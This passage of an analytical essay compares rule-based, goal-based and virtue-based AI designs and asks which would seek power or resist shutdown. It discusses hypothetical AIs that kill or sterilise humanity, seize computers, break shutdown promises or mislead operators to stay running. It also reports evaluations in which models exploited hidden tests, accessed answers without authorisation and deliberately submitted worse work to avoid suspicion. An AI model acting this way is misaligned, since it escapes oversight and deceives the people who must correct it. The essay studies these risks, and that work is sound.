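This count doesn't apply to an agent that minimises only its own violations. Being switched off always means zero further violations, so we can't assign shutdown a higher number of violations without misdescribing it. This rules out the permutations that would redirect the agent towards survival, so the theorem's second condition fails. Shutdown doesn't guarantee zero further violations for an agent that counts other people's violations, and preventing millions of people from breaking a rule takes a great deal of power, whatever the rule.

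Anthropic chose side constraints for Claude. Its hard constraints restrict Claude's own actions and "are not broader goals that Claude should otherwise promote". They forbid Claude from helping with a biological attack, but don't require it to prevent one. Anthropic accepts the unattractive consequence that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop somebody else from carrying out a much more dangerous attack. The benefit is that the constraints can never conflict with one another, because Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing to act. An agent that minimises violations can't always rely on refusing, since doing nothing may allow more violations than acting would.

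### Whether a deontological AI would be safe

D'Alessandro asks what might happen if developers gave a powerful AI one of the deontological theories that philosophers defend, and concludes that many standard forms of deontology would not make it especially safe. He counts an AI as safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and concentrates on extreme harms such as human extinction. He tests moderate, contractualist and non-aggregative deontology, and more briefly a libertarian version.

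Moderate deontology holds that harming someone is wrong unless the benefits are much greater than the harm. D'Alessandro applies this to having children. Creating a person causes all the pain and pleasure in that person's life. If the pleasure isn't much greater than the pain, creating the person is wrong, even if the life is well worth living. For example, if benefits had to be ten times as great as harms, it would be wrong to create someone whose life has three times as much pleasure as pain. If the theory also gives us little or no reason to create happy people, the only permissible course may be to stop having children, which would lead to extinction.

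D'Alessandro also discusses the "paralysis argument" of the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, which extends this reasoning to everyday acts. Driving to a shop can slightly change when other people conceive a child, and therefore which child they have. The driver then partly causes everything that happens to that child and its descendants, including a great deal of harm. Many deontologists consider causing harm more serious than allowing it, and doing nothing merely allows it, so it seems we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill use this conclusion, which they don't endorse, to press deontologists to revise their theory or give more weight to the distant future.

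Contractualist deontology bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many versions forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent. Nobody can consent to being born, so this rule could forbid having children, which would lead to extinction. People might reject the rule for that reason, but an AI that was certain of its own principles could dismiss their objections as unreasonable.

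Non-aggregative deontology denies that two deaths are worse than one, because no single person suffers both. Some of its defenders would flip a coin weighted by group size to decide whether to save a smaller or a larger group. D'Alessandro points out that if the choice were between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, this method would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

Libertarian deontology focuses on people's ownership of themselves, and creating a child doesn't obviously violate that ownership. But the theory may leave too much freedom to someone who buys up a vital resource or engineers a virus in a garage.

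These arguments show that a theory might condemn having children, but they don't show that an AI would do anything to stop it. The best reply to D'Alessandro, which he considers himself, is that most deontologists think their rules are *agent-relative*, meaning that each agent is responsible for its own conduct. On this view, an agent shouldn't kill one person even to prevent five other killings. An AI with agent-relative rules might refuse to help create new people, but D'Alessandro agrees that it presumably wouldn't kill everyone to stop them from having children.

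He thinks the danger could return in two ways. First, the AI might try to prevent its own future violations. Suppose it expects people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle other galaxies and create at least 10²³ new beings. If it wants to minimise the number of wrongs it will ever commit, killing the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today could seem the lesser wrong. Several philosophers defend the principle that we should violate a few rights now if that is necessary to avoid violating more later. Even an AI that refused to commit any wrong in the process might decide that sterilising everyone without killing them was permissible.

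The second is that the AI might care whether others follow its rules. It could then try to persuade humanity to stop having children, which most theories would allow. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could persuade or coerce the rest. D'Alessandro argues that extinction would still be a tragedy if people agreed to it under pressure from a highly persuasive AI.

The first danger depends mainly on whether the AI must never break a rule or must minimise violations. An AI that must not kill now can't kill people to avoid committing wrongs later, however many it expects to commit. A clear rule against sterilising people without their consent would deal with the other case. Persuasion is harder to exclude, because it need not break any rule. But a side constraint against creating people doesn't give the AI a reason to persuade others. That reason comes from also believing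 that the world is better if other people obey the constraint.

D'Alessandro's argument is therefore stronger against giving an AI a complete moral theory, which would supply its goals as well as its limits, than against giving it a few prohibitions. He doubts that developers could make such a theory safe just by adding prohibitions. If the theory gives the AI a duty that it can fulfil only by promoting extinction, and a safety rule forbids this, it isn't clear what the AI should do. Barrington would rank the safety rule higher, but someone would still have to word it so that the AI couldn't get around it.

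D'Alessandro also notes that when people find that their moral theory recommends extinction, they usually take this as evidence against it, and that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. He doesn't claim that moral training is pointless or could never produce safe behaviour.

### The rigidity of rules

In *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo objects that rules draw a rigid line, which is often either too restrictive or too permissive. A rule against delaying a shutdown would be too restrictive if it stopped an AI from asking for one more minute while a surgeon was relying on it. Ngo also points out that something harmless for one AI to do might be very harmful if a million did it. If a rule let each AI buy up to a millionth of the world's computer chips, a million AIs could buy them all without breaking it.

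Anthropic largely agrees about the drawbacks of rules. When it announced the constitution, it wrote that specific rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly when a model follows them too rigidly or meets a situation nobody foresaw. The constitution therefore relies mostly on judgement, and keeps strict rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. In the constitution, Anthropic also warns that a narrow rule can affect a model's wider character. If a model learns to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

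Ngo adds that people can fight over an AI's rules. Whoever writes an AI's principles decides what it will refuse to do, and whoever has access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can try to train those principles out. A rule that keeps an AI from taking power may therefore shift the struggle for power to the people who control the AI.

An exception makes a rule less rigid, but it can also give an agent with a goal a new way to avoid shutdown. Suppose a rule forbids all resistance to shutdown, so that no permutation of the agent's goal favours survival. The developers then add an exception for an AI looking after a patient. If the agent can arrange to be looking after a patient when the operator comes to switch it off, it has a permitted way to survive, and half of the permutations favour taking it. A second exception that leads to a different outcome raises the share to two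 thirds, the same as when the rule forbade only hacking.

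## Agents that act from virtues

Suppose developers try to train an AI to be a loyal friend, but it ends up with a trait that resembles loyalty and differs from it in ways nobody intended. In 2025, the AI researcher Matt MacDermott asked whether there is any reason to expect that acting on such a trait would involve taking over the world.

MacDermott accepts that some version of instrumental convergence is surely true of agents that only want to bring about an outcome. Power would probably still help such an agent if developers gave it a slightly wrong goal. But it is hard to see why seizing power would be the best way for an agent to be a loyal friend, even if its loyalty were slightly flawed.

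MacDermott's agent can still plan. For example, being a good friend may require it to organise a birthday party, and it will then choose the venue and date based on their consequences. "Virtue" here means any trait an agent tries to embody, including traits nobody would admire. MacDermott did not know how to define such an agent mathematically, and the answer to the question depends on the definition.

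### A total, a standard or a practice

An agent could treat honesty as a quantity to maximise, scoring each act for honesty and choosing the course of action with the highest total. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* suggested a similar design, in which the AI's utility function covers its own virtues instead of states of the world.

An agent could also use honesty as a standard for what it does now, scoring each available act for honesty and picking the highest-scoring one. It may have to predict consequences, because whether a remark is misleading depends on what the listener will conclude from it. But the score doesn't include honest acts the agent might perform later.

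*After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer in The Gradient, describes something between the two. Grietzer treats a virtue as a *practice*, a term inspired by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. An agent devoted to kindness wants more kindness in future, but tries to increase it only through kind acts. Grietzer's slogan is "promote x x-ingly", where x can be kindness, honesty, mathematics or democracy.

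Grietzer also gives a rough decision rule. The agent rates an act by adding two terms:

(value of the act's own x-ness) + (value of the total x-ness expected from the agent's later acts)

Both terms have an upper limit, and the limit on the second is lower. Suppose the first can reach 1 and the second 0.3. The agent will then choose a slightly less kind act if this makes its later conduct much kinder, but it won't do something cruel, however great the later benefit.

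In all three cases, the parameter is the list of scores that the agent gives to acts. The agents differ in how many scores they use for a single choice and how much weight they give to the later ones.

### A promise that leads to shutdown

Suppose an AI has promised to switch itself off when it finishes a job. Keeping the promise scores 1, and the AI then never acts again. Breaking the promise scores 0, but the AI can then perform ten more acts that score 1 each.

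| How the agent treats the virtue | Keep the promise | Break the promise | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over time | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 | break |
| Standard for the present act | 1 | 0 | keep |
| Practice, with a limit of 0.3 on the future | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + at most 0.3 | keep |

The agent that adds up its virtue breaks its promise so that it can behave better later, and would do so for just two later good acts. The other agents would keep the promise even if breaking it would let them perform a million good acts later.

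Grietzer warns that an AI that wanted to maximise its transparency over its lifetime could become extremely power-seeking, because people might one day modify it to be less transparent and it could prevent this by taking control of the world. If it had several virtues that sometimes conflicted when it dealt with people, it might even kill everyone and replace them with beings with whom the virtues never conflict. These problems come from maximising a lifetime total, and they arise even though the AI understands correctly what transparency is.

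An agent that maximises a total score doesn't always have an incentive to survive. If an honest act scores 0 and a lie scores −1, the agent does best by switching itself off, like the agent in the previous section that minimised its own violations. A short time limit also weakens the incentive. One participant in the discussion of MacDermott's question imagined a superintelligent child who wants to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes. The child wouldn't spend that time taking over the world's candy factories.

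### When the standard is wrong

MacDermott asks about agents whose standard is mistaken, and we can represent a mistake by moving scores between acts. Suppose training has swapped the scores of the two acts, so that breaking the promise scores 1 and keeping it scores 0. An agent that judges only its present act now breaks the promise and stays on. Because swapping the scores can change the outcome from shutdown to survival or back again, the procedure is retargetable in both directions and has no tendency towards power.

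An agent that adds up its scores behaves very differently. The example has twelve scores, one for each of the two present acts and ten later ones. Eleven are 1 and one is 0. Wherever the 0 falls, the agent breaks the promise, because eleven scores count towards breaking it and only one counts towards keeping it. If only one act scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the agent would still break the promise in eleven of the twelve arrangements.

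Grietzer's rule falls in between. If the two present acts have very different scores, swapping them gives an even split, as before. If their scores are close, the value of the future decides the choice, and the agent stays on both before and after the swap.

We can estimate the size of this effect by giving every act an independent random score between 0 and 1. For the practice, we assume that staying on adds the full amount the limit allows.

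| How the agent treats the virtue | Share of random standards under which it stays on |
|---|---|
| Total over time | all but 1 in 479,001,600 |
| Practice, with a limit of 0.3 on the future | 75.5% |
| Practice, with a limit of 0.1 on the future | 59.5% |
| Standard for the present act | 50% |

The practice therefore keeps some tendency to survive. This fits Tarsney's guess that agents with preferences about their own acts would still tend to seek power. A designer could reduce the tendency by lowering the limit, but the agent would then care less about remaining virtuous.

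The limit also applies to each choice separately. Suppose the operators decide every day whether to switch the agent off, and a slightly misleading report would persuade them not to. That report scores 0.8 instead of 1. With a limit of 0.3, the agent loses 0.2 by misleading the operators but can gain 0.3 by staying on, so it might mislead them every day for years.

The permutations split evenly for the present-act standard only because one act leads to shutdown and one doesn't. How often a mistaken standard favours staying on depends on the number of acts on each side, as it did for the agent that scored buttons in the corridor. If five of the six available acts kept the AI running, five sixths of the permutations would favour staying on.

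However, this assumes that the standard doesn't just rank outcomes. If an AI understands loyalty as leaving its friend as well off as possible, scoring its acts for loyalty amounts to ranking their outcomes. A mistaken version of the standard ranks those outcomes differently, and the power-seeking theorems apply again. Honesty probably carries less of this risk than loyalty or kindness, because we can usually tell whether a statement is honest without predicting its long-term consequences.

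### Why a practice might sustain itself

An agent that keeps its promises whatever the consequences may not achieve much. Grietzer argues that some practices avoid this problem because acting well in them also promotes them effectively. The *material efficacy condition* requires that, in ordinary circumstances, the acts within a practice that best exemplify it also do roughly the most to bring about more of it.

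Grietzer's main example is mathematics, and it draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of many other kinds. A strong theorem may suggest a clearer theory, which then helps someone else find an elegant proof. A mathematician who wants the subject to flourish can therefore usually help it most by doing good mathematics. But if a billionaire offered to give the subject 100 billion dollars once a leading mathematician had done some long division by hand, the long division would do more good than a brilliant proof.

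In another example, someone who dreams of being a great actor could first become President of the United States, then use their fame to attract the best directors. Or they could start in a regional theatre, where good performances would attract better directors, who would in turn improve their performances. The presidency would give them more power of every kind, while the theatre would give them skills and a reputation useful for little besides acting. Grietzer's condition requires routes like the theatre to make up for most of the general power a person gives up by taking them.

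Whether honesty or kindness meets this condition is an empirical question. Grietzer's examples don't settle it, because they come mostly from fields where other people reward good work. The virtuous route may be much slower for an AI that can deceive its audience or do without one.

A reader of Grietzer's essay objected that the argument doesn't explain what the nature of a machine is. If a machine's nature is to optimise, the reader wrote, the slogan becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which rules nothing out. If machines have another kind of excellence, we need a reason to expect it to resemble human virtue. This is a good objection to Grietzer's claim that practices come naturally to AIs, but it doesn't affect the decision rule, which works the same way for any x that an agent can score.

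### Would an AI mathematician seize the world's computers?

An AI that cares only about promoting mathematics mathematically might seem to have a reason to take as much computing power as it could, because more would help it prove more theorems. Grietzer thinks the prospects for avoiding such power-seeking are good, "but not simple".

Such an AI would try to influence the future only by producing excellent mathematics, which is the reason for optimism. It wouldn't bribe a funding agency or threaten a rival, because neither is a way of doing mathematics. Grietzer compares this with science and, citing the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, argues that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would predictably resort to fraud whenever they thought it would help. Science works better when scientists try to promote it by doing good science.

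Deciding which steps count as part of doing mathematics is difficult. A human mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI might open a programming console, search the web for new papers or harvest the Earth for computing power. Grietzer argues that a practice plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude harvesting the Earth, but allows that there may be several good candidates for these boundaries.

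Where one act ends and the next begins can decide what the AI does. Suppose the AI can find a proof worth 0.6 with the computers it has, and a proof worth 1 with all the computers on Earth. If seizing the computers is a separate act, it has a mathematical score of 0 and its effect on the AI's future work is worth at most 0.3, so the AI will write the proof worth 0.6 instead. But if seizing the computers is one step in a long act of proving a theorem, the whole act scores 1 and the AI will choose it. The limit on future effects doesn't prevent this, because the benefit falls within the present act.

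The same problem affects an agent that applies a standard only to its present act. It has little scope for planning a takeover if it judges one message at a time, but if it judges a ten-year project as a single act, it may choose the project for its results and treat the steps along the way as details.

Mathematicians also need someone to supply them with offices and computers. Grietzer suggests that this kind of help can be a practice with its own standards, which the helper should follow in the same spirit. A good couples' therapist, for example, supports a relationship without being part of it. But following these standards protects only the people being helped. A therapist AI on Mars could look after its couple perfectly and still harvest the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist.

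Grietzer's answer is to add virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as kindness, honesty, respect and peacefulness. The AI should then do mathematics kindly and also acquire its computers kindly. So a love of mathematics would not make the AI safe by itself. Everyone else's protection would depend mostly on the general virtues, and on whether the AI applied them to each step of its work.

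### Whether more power means more virtue

Gordon Worley objected to MacDermott that power is useful to an agent whatever it wants, even if it wants to be virtuous. An AI with more power could do more good deeds. Even an AI that wanted to be an equal partner to others might gain a great deal of power and use it to enforce equality on everyone.

Another participant replied that the AI would only take the virtuous action, not optimise for virtue. Worley asked how an agent could do that without optimising for taking virtuous actions. But an agent can choose the most virtuous act available now without trying to increase the number of virtuous acts it will perform later. Forcing everyone to be equal doesn't treat them as equals now, so an AI that judged its present act by equality would reject it.

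Worley argues that because power would help an agent, the agent will pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates these two claims and notes that many accounts of instrumental convergence establish only the first, then assume or argue that the second follows. The second does follow for an agent that maximises its total virtue, if it knows how to get power and finds the drawbacks small enough. But if an agent judges only its present act, power can be useful to it without raising that act's score.

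MacDermott thought Worley had identified the central question, which is whether a powerful agent might work hard now to be able to embody its virtue in future, or embody it now and give up some of that ability. MacDermott found both conceivable, and admitted that the hopeful answer needs an argument about which kind of agent people are likely to build. Worley liked the idea of virtuous AI but doubted that anyone could define virtue precisely enough to stop it from turning back into ordinary optimisation.

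### Whether a virtue can guide choices at all

A commenter called tailcalled raised a more basic doubt, that a virtue may be a finished policy rather than a way of choosing one. To program a loyal friend, a developer would have to imagine the situations a friend might face and write code for each. The program wouldn't tend to seek power, because the developer would specify each behaviour separately and could add any exceptions. But the developer's work would grow with the number of situations, as it does for an agent that looks up its responses in a table.

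Nobody has to write down a chess program's response to each position, because the program searches through possible moves and compares the resulting positions using one short list of piece values. tailcalled looked for an equally general way to turn intelligence into virtuous action but did not find a convincing one.

David Manheim replied that virtue ethics does have a use for intelligence, which Aristotle called practical wisdom and which involves understanding what will follow from an act. Being a good friend takes interpretation, since the same remark can comfort one person and hurt another. tailcalled agreed that a virtuous procedure could predict consequences, but said that it would still need a rule for choosing, like picking the option with the highest expected utility. Manheim answered that anything that makes decisions implies a utility function. But a utility function that only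 describes an agent's choices doesn't provide such a rule.

A standard for the present act does provide a decision procedure. The agent predicts what each act would lead to, judges how well the act exemplifies the virtue in those circumstances, and picks the act that scores highest. Turner and Tadepalli analysed a procedure of this form in the case of an agent that chooses its first move in Montezuma's Revenge by the reward for each action. Judging the acts is the hard part. Grietzer suggests that a language model could rate acts for a virtue during training. Such a model can give an answer in situations that no programmer foresaw, but it is less certain that the answers would be good.

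An example from the same discussion shows why a goal can't easily replace a virtue. Suppose an AI has to record the temperature in a greenhouse. If its goal is to minimise the difference between the record and the temperature, it might heat the greenhouse to match a wrong entry. An honest agent reads the thermometer and writes down the number. Its honesty lies in making the record depend on the temperature, which the final state of the greenhouse doesn't show.

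Some researchers embrace the idea of a virtue as a property of a policy. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe virtues as stable habits that persist when an agent's incentives, partners or surroundings change. They discuss a method called affinity-based reinforcement learning, which starts from a template of virtuous behaviour. The agent maximises

expected reward − λ × (average squared difference between its action probabilities and the template's).

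The number λ sets how closely the agent must follow the template. When other researchers tested the method in a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased.

In our terms, the template is a built-in bias. Suppose it assigns probability 0.9 to keeping a promise, and breaking the promise gives 1 more reward than keeping it. The agent then keeps its promise with probability 0.9 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.4 when λ is 1 and 0.8 when λ is 5. If we swap the rewards, this probability rises above 0.9. The swap changes the agent's favoured action from breaking the promise to keeping it only when λ is below 1.25, because above that value the agent already favours keeping it.

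As with a fixed penalty, the λ needed to protect the promise depends on how much the agent could gain by breaking it. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether reinforcement learning can use such methods without eventually reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward. If it can't, an agent might learn to treat virtue as one more quantity to maximise.

### Planning in the service of a virtue

In MacDermott's example, the loyal friend uses a planner to organise the birthday party. Jeremy Gillen objected that this arrangement hides most of the difficulty. The planner chooses acts by their results, so developers have to make sure that it serves the virtue and doesn't take over. If they knew how to do that, they could make a planner serve people without involving virtues.

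The planner is also retargetable by design. Its parameter is the task, and it would be useless if a new task couldn't redirect it. Suppose it has found two ways to get a hall for the party. An ordinary booking has a 90% chance of success, while breaking into the booking system and cancelling someone else's event has a 99% chance. The planner will choose the break-in if the AI uses its virtues only to choose the task, but the AI will make an ordinary booking if it also judges each plan by its kindness.

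Gillen doesn't think the planner would seek unlimited power for a task like this. An agent has a reason to gain only as much power as helps with its goal, which may be none for an easy, limited task. Gillen assumes that the planner doesn't try to maximise its chance of success. For example, a planner that accepts any chance of success above 85% doesn't need to break into the booking system.

Hard tasks may require an AI to seize power. Gillen expects people to want AIs that can stop other AIs from taking over, and becoming very powerful may be the easiest way to do that. If the best honest plan has a 2% chance of success and seizing control of the world's computers has a 60% chance, no planner can reach a reasonable threshold for the probability of success without seizing them.

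MacDermott replied that an agent might consider fewer plans if it performed the task for the sake of a virtue. Gillen agreed, but said that this is true of any goal that serves a further purpose, so virtue adds nothing special. Both points seem right. A virtuous AI that judged each plan would reject the seizure and accept a 2% chance of success, so it would be safe but would probably fail. People who badly wanted the task done might use a less scrupulous AI instead.

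Grietzer argues that virtue does add something, because an agent can apply it at every level. Suppose a democratic government sets up a secret police force to find and kill opponents of democracy, and increases its funding whenever it reports a new one. The police may grow until they distort the policy they were meant to serve. A government that promotes democracy only democratically wouldn't set up such a force. Similarly, an honest AI would require its planner to plan honestly, and the planner would require the same of any process it started. A goal doesn't carry over like this, because a process can help achieve it without sharing it. But this reply works only if the standard governs the planner's own choices. If the standard only checks the finished plan, the planner could learn to make harmful plans look acceptable, much as the maximiser in Barrington's design could learn what its vetoer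 missed.

### Ngo's case for virtues

Ngo has made the most direct proposal to give AIs virtues. He worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI before leaving to study virtue ethics and the foundations of cooperation, according to The Metagame's podcast interview *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*.

Besides goals and rules, *Aligning to Virtues* considers simple obedience. An obedient AI may not want power for itself, but its user could order it to help with terrorism or support a dictatorship. People would therefore compete to control it. Ngo doubts that we can draw a sharp line between an AI that seeks power and one that obeys a power-seeking user. An obedient agent is about as retargetable as an agent can be, because every instruction can give it a new goal. If the agent also has a standard that users can't change, that limits what they can redirect it to do.

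Ngo points out that we would want politicians to have integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty, and to know how to balance these, rather than only maximise some value, follow fixed rules or obey orders. An AI with such virtues could also respond to its circumstances. It might treat an instruction from a president differently from the same instruction from an ordinary person, or be more careful about an instruction that a million copies of it had received.

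Ngo also expects virtues to help AIs cooperate. Honest agents can trust one another and reward honesty in others. A firm commitment to honesty might survive attempts to train it away, because an honest agent is less likely than a consequentialist to talk itself into a white lie. If so, developers could let outsiders modify their models with less risk of misuse.

Ngo thinks that people agree more about virtues than about most other values. Voters who disagree about whether a politician has done good may still agree that the politician is brave or dishonest. Several commenters found this agreement superficial. One asked whom a kind AI should be kind to, what a dutiful AI has a duty towards, and whether an AI's honour would be the kind that leads to killings. Another argued that people have similar virtues partly because they depend on one another, and that advanced AI could make them independent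 enough to diverge.

One commenter replied that developers who could reliably train an AI to have the right virtues could probably train it to have the right goals, and should do that instead. Someone answered that virtue seems easier to teach, since we can train dogs to be good but not to be good consequentialists. The count over mistaken standards suggests another answer. Even if training is equally imprecise in both cases, a slightly wrong goal still tends to make power useful, while a slightly wrong standard for present acts doesn't. This defence is only partial, because an AI with a wrong standard could still do terrible things for reasons unrelated to power.

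The same commenter worried that virtues leave too much room for reinterpretation. An AI could decide that an opponent had broken a promise, so attacking them was just, or that some group lacked civilised virtues, so ruling over it was kind. People have often reasoned like this. The commenter argued that a consequentialist has less reason to, because misjudging a situation usually leads to worse results by its own standards. An agent with a planner may gain from interpreting its virtues loosely, because that allows more of its plans, while an agent that only judges its present acts gains nothing from doing so.

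Virtues may also include a wish to make others virtuous. Grietzer allows for this with an optional third term in the decision rule that counts the virtue of everyone else's future acts. If this term had no limit, the agent would have the same reason to seek power as an agent that minimises everyone's lies. With a low enough limit, it would try to influence others only when doing so barely reduced its own virtue.

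Another critic feared that a fair and honest AI would lose to a rival that did whatever was necessary to win. If Grietzer's condition of material efficacy holds, a virtuous agent loses little effectiveness in ordinary circumstances, but this may not be true of a contest between powerful AIs. Honest AIs could try to cooperate only with one another, but they would need a way to recognise honesty. One commenter suggested that people might have to examine an AI's internal workings to tell whether it is honest.

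Ngo thinks the main disadvantage of virtues is that they leave an AI more freedom in how it decides, which makes it harder to tell whether training has worked. Suppose an AI delays its shutdown by a minute because a surgeon is relying on it. If it has a rule against delay, its developers know it broke the rule. If it is supposed to be kind, they have to judge whether the delay was kind, and an AI that wanted to stay on for other reasons could give the same explanation.

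## Retargetable training behind a fixed character

Suppose developers train Pac-Man with a reward of 10 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 0 for the ghost, and he learns the habit of turning right and eating the cherry. He keeps no copy of the rewards, so changing them after training doesn't change what he does. His decision procedure has no parameter that we could permute, but the training process does, because different rewards would have given him a different habit.

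Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. Training takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each possible policy some probability, since the result depends partly on chance. Each policy makes some outcomes more likely than others. Together, these two steps give a probability of each outcome for each parameter, which is all the retargetability theorem requires.

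If training always finds the best outcome, Pac-Man eats a fruit under four of the six permutations of his rewards. But each permutation trains a different Pac-Man, so we can't infer from the count what any of them would do in a new maze, where a habit of turning right might lead to a ghost.

A trained agent would need goals that carry over to new situations in order to seek power there. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that very capable agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different rewards would instil different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. They don't assume that such an agent would aim at reward itself, because reward can shape a network during training without becoming its goal.

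### A criterion for training

Turner gives a condition under which training produces an orbit-level tendency. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and the permutation φᵢ swaps A with its copy Bᵢ. Let f(A | u) be the probability that an agent trained on the utility function u ends up choosing from A. The condition is that, for every copy and every u in a set closed under permutation,

f(A | u) ≤ f(Bᵢ | φᵢ·u).

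If we move the rewards for A to one of its copies, training must be at least as likely to lead to the copy as it was to lead to A.

The proof is short if A and B don't overlap and the agent always ends up in one or the other. If training on u favours A, it leads to A more than half the time. Training on φᵢ·u then leads to Bᵢ more than half the time, so it favours B. Two different permutations φᵢ and φⱼ can't turn utility functions that favour A into the same function, because training on that function would lead to Bᵢ more than half the time and also to Bⱼ more than half the time, which is impossible because the two copies don't overlap. Each utility function that favours A therefore has n counterparts that favour B, and it shares none of them with any other function that favours A.

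If the agent can also end up outside A and B, the condition guarantees only a tendency of strength 1. Strength n follows if each swap also leaves the chances of reaching the other copies unchanged.

In Turner's worked example, an agent can go up, right or down. One action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how good each action is and updates it after each try. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the other two. All estimates start at −100, so any action the agent has tried looks better than one it hasn't.

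Suppose the reward is for going down. The agent misses it on the first step with probability 2/3, and on each later step with probability 1 − ε/2. Its chance of never going down in 100 steps is therefore

(2/3) × (1 − ε/2)⁹⁹.

Once the agent goes down and observes the reward, it learns to go down. If it never goes down, it is equally likely to settle on up or right. The table gives the probability of each result when ε is 0.1.

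| Training steps | Learns the rewarded action | Learns each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .333 | .333 |
| 10 | .580 | .210 |
| 100 | .996 | .002 |

Moving the reward to another action moves these probabilities with it, so the condition holds. After 10 or 100 steps, training favours down under one of the three reward functions and up or right under the other two, which is a tendency of strength 2. After a single step, the agent has learned nothing useful. It is more likely to go up or right than down under all three reward functions, because up and right are two of the three actions.

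Turner also describes a version with a trillion actions, of which only two lead right and the rest lead up or down in equal numbers. In 100 steps, the agent has less than one chance in a billion of going right. Moving the reward from down to right no longer teaches it to go right, so the condition fails for that swap. Down is now more likely than right under all three reward functions. If going right were the only way to gain power, this agent would almost never gain it, whatever its developers rewarded.

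### Learning to leave the first room

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli also used Montezuma's Revenge to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable because they explore more. DQN (2015) couldn't train an agent to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the temple's items could redirect it to another room. Go-Explore (2021) could explore much more of the temple and record how to get back to what it had found. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expected it to be much more retargetable, though they didn't test this by permuting its rewards.

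Turner and Tadepalli also imagine an algorithm that can explore only three more rooms, where an agent can add a sword to the first room's key or take the sword alone. They assume that every item has a different positive reward. They argue that if training produces an agent that stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two rewards will make the agent leave. But the agent does best by holding both items, so an algorithm that always found the best combination would make it leave even without the swap.

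A harder test is to reward the agent only for being at the starting position, then swap this reward with the one for finishing the game. Almost any algorithm can learn to stand still, but finishing a long game with no reward along the way takes a very good one. Turner and Tadepalli thought the same limitation explained why agents of the time weren't dangerous. Those agents might have earned more reward by resisting being switched off, but they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions this would take.

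Recent evidence weakens that reassurance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It also cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. Neither model was taking power over people, but both reached a result by indirect routes that DQN could never have found.

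### Models that begin by imitating

Turner named imitation learning as an exception. An agent that learns by copying demonstrations doesn't take a utility function as input, so permuting the utility function can't redirect it. The agent is also biased towards what its demonstrators did, which rarely includes seizing power.

This is true of imitation as Turner defines it, but the demonstrations are also an input. If developers replace recordings of careful drivers with recordings of reckless ones, the same algorithm will produce a reckless driver. Imitation learning is therefore retargetable through its examples, and whoever picks them has the influence that a reward function's designer would otherwise have.

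Present language models also do more than imitate. They first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, which reintroduces a reward function. Developers often penalise the model for straying from its starting point, which gives the softmax with a base described earlier. If β is the strength of the penalty, a plan that the starting model would choose one time in a million reaches a probability of one half once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 13.8β, so a large enough reward can overcome the bias from imitation. Limited exploration gives some further protection, because training can reinforce a plan only after the model has tried it, and the starting model would try this one about once in a million attempts.

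The result of reinforcement learning depends on the model it starts from. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies this with a simple mathematical model. One of the main patterns it finds is that behaviours which are more likely at the start of training get reinforced more.

Chance can also affect which character training produces. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model on questions about itself and moral dilemmas, and let it score its own answers from 0 to 9 as the reward. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one of two ways of asking for the score. One model came to claim human-like feelings, another became a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model had always correctly identified itself as Qwen,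 but afterwards one version called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong describes this as a toy project, but it illustrates that a training process can produce many characters without being retargetable in any useful sense, because nobody could have used the random seed to choose one.

### A written document as the parameter

Developers who want a model to have a particular character may describe that character in a document and train the model to fit it. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the hard constraints are rules, while most of the rest is closer to virtues. When developers use such a document to produce or grade training examples, its text is a parameter of the training process, but not necessarily of the finished model, which may never receive the text as input.

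To count the permutations of a text, we first have to divide it into entries, and the count depends on how we divide it. Suppose a document ranks three aims: accepting correction, helping the user and protecting bystanders. An operator orders a shutdown when staying on would help both the user and a bystander, and the trained agent follows whichever aim comes first. It shuts down under two of the six possible rankings and stays on under the other four. If we treat helping and protecting as a single aim, it shuts down under one of two. Neither count shows which ranking a developer would choose after thinking about which aim should come first.

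We can avoid the problem by treating each whole document as one value of a parameter and observing what changes when developers switch documents. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one deontological and one based on Aristotle's account of virtue. The fourth described a subordinate agent that accepts its goals from humans.

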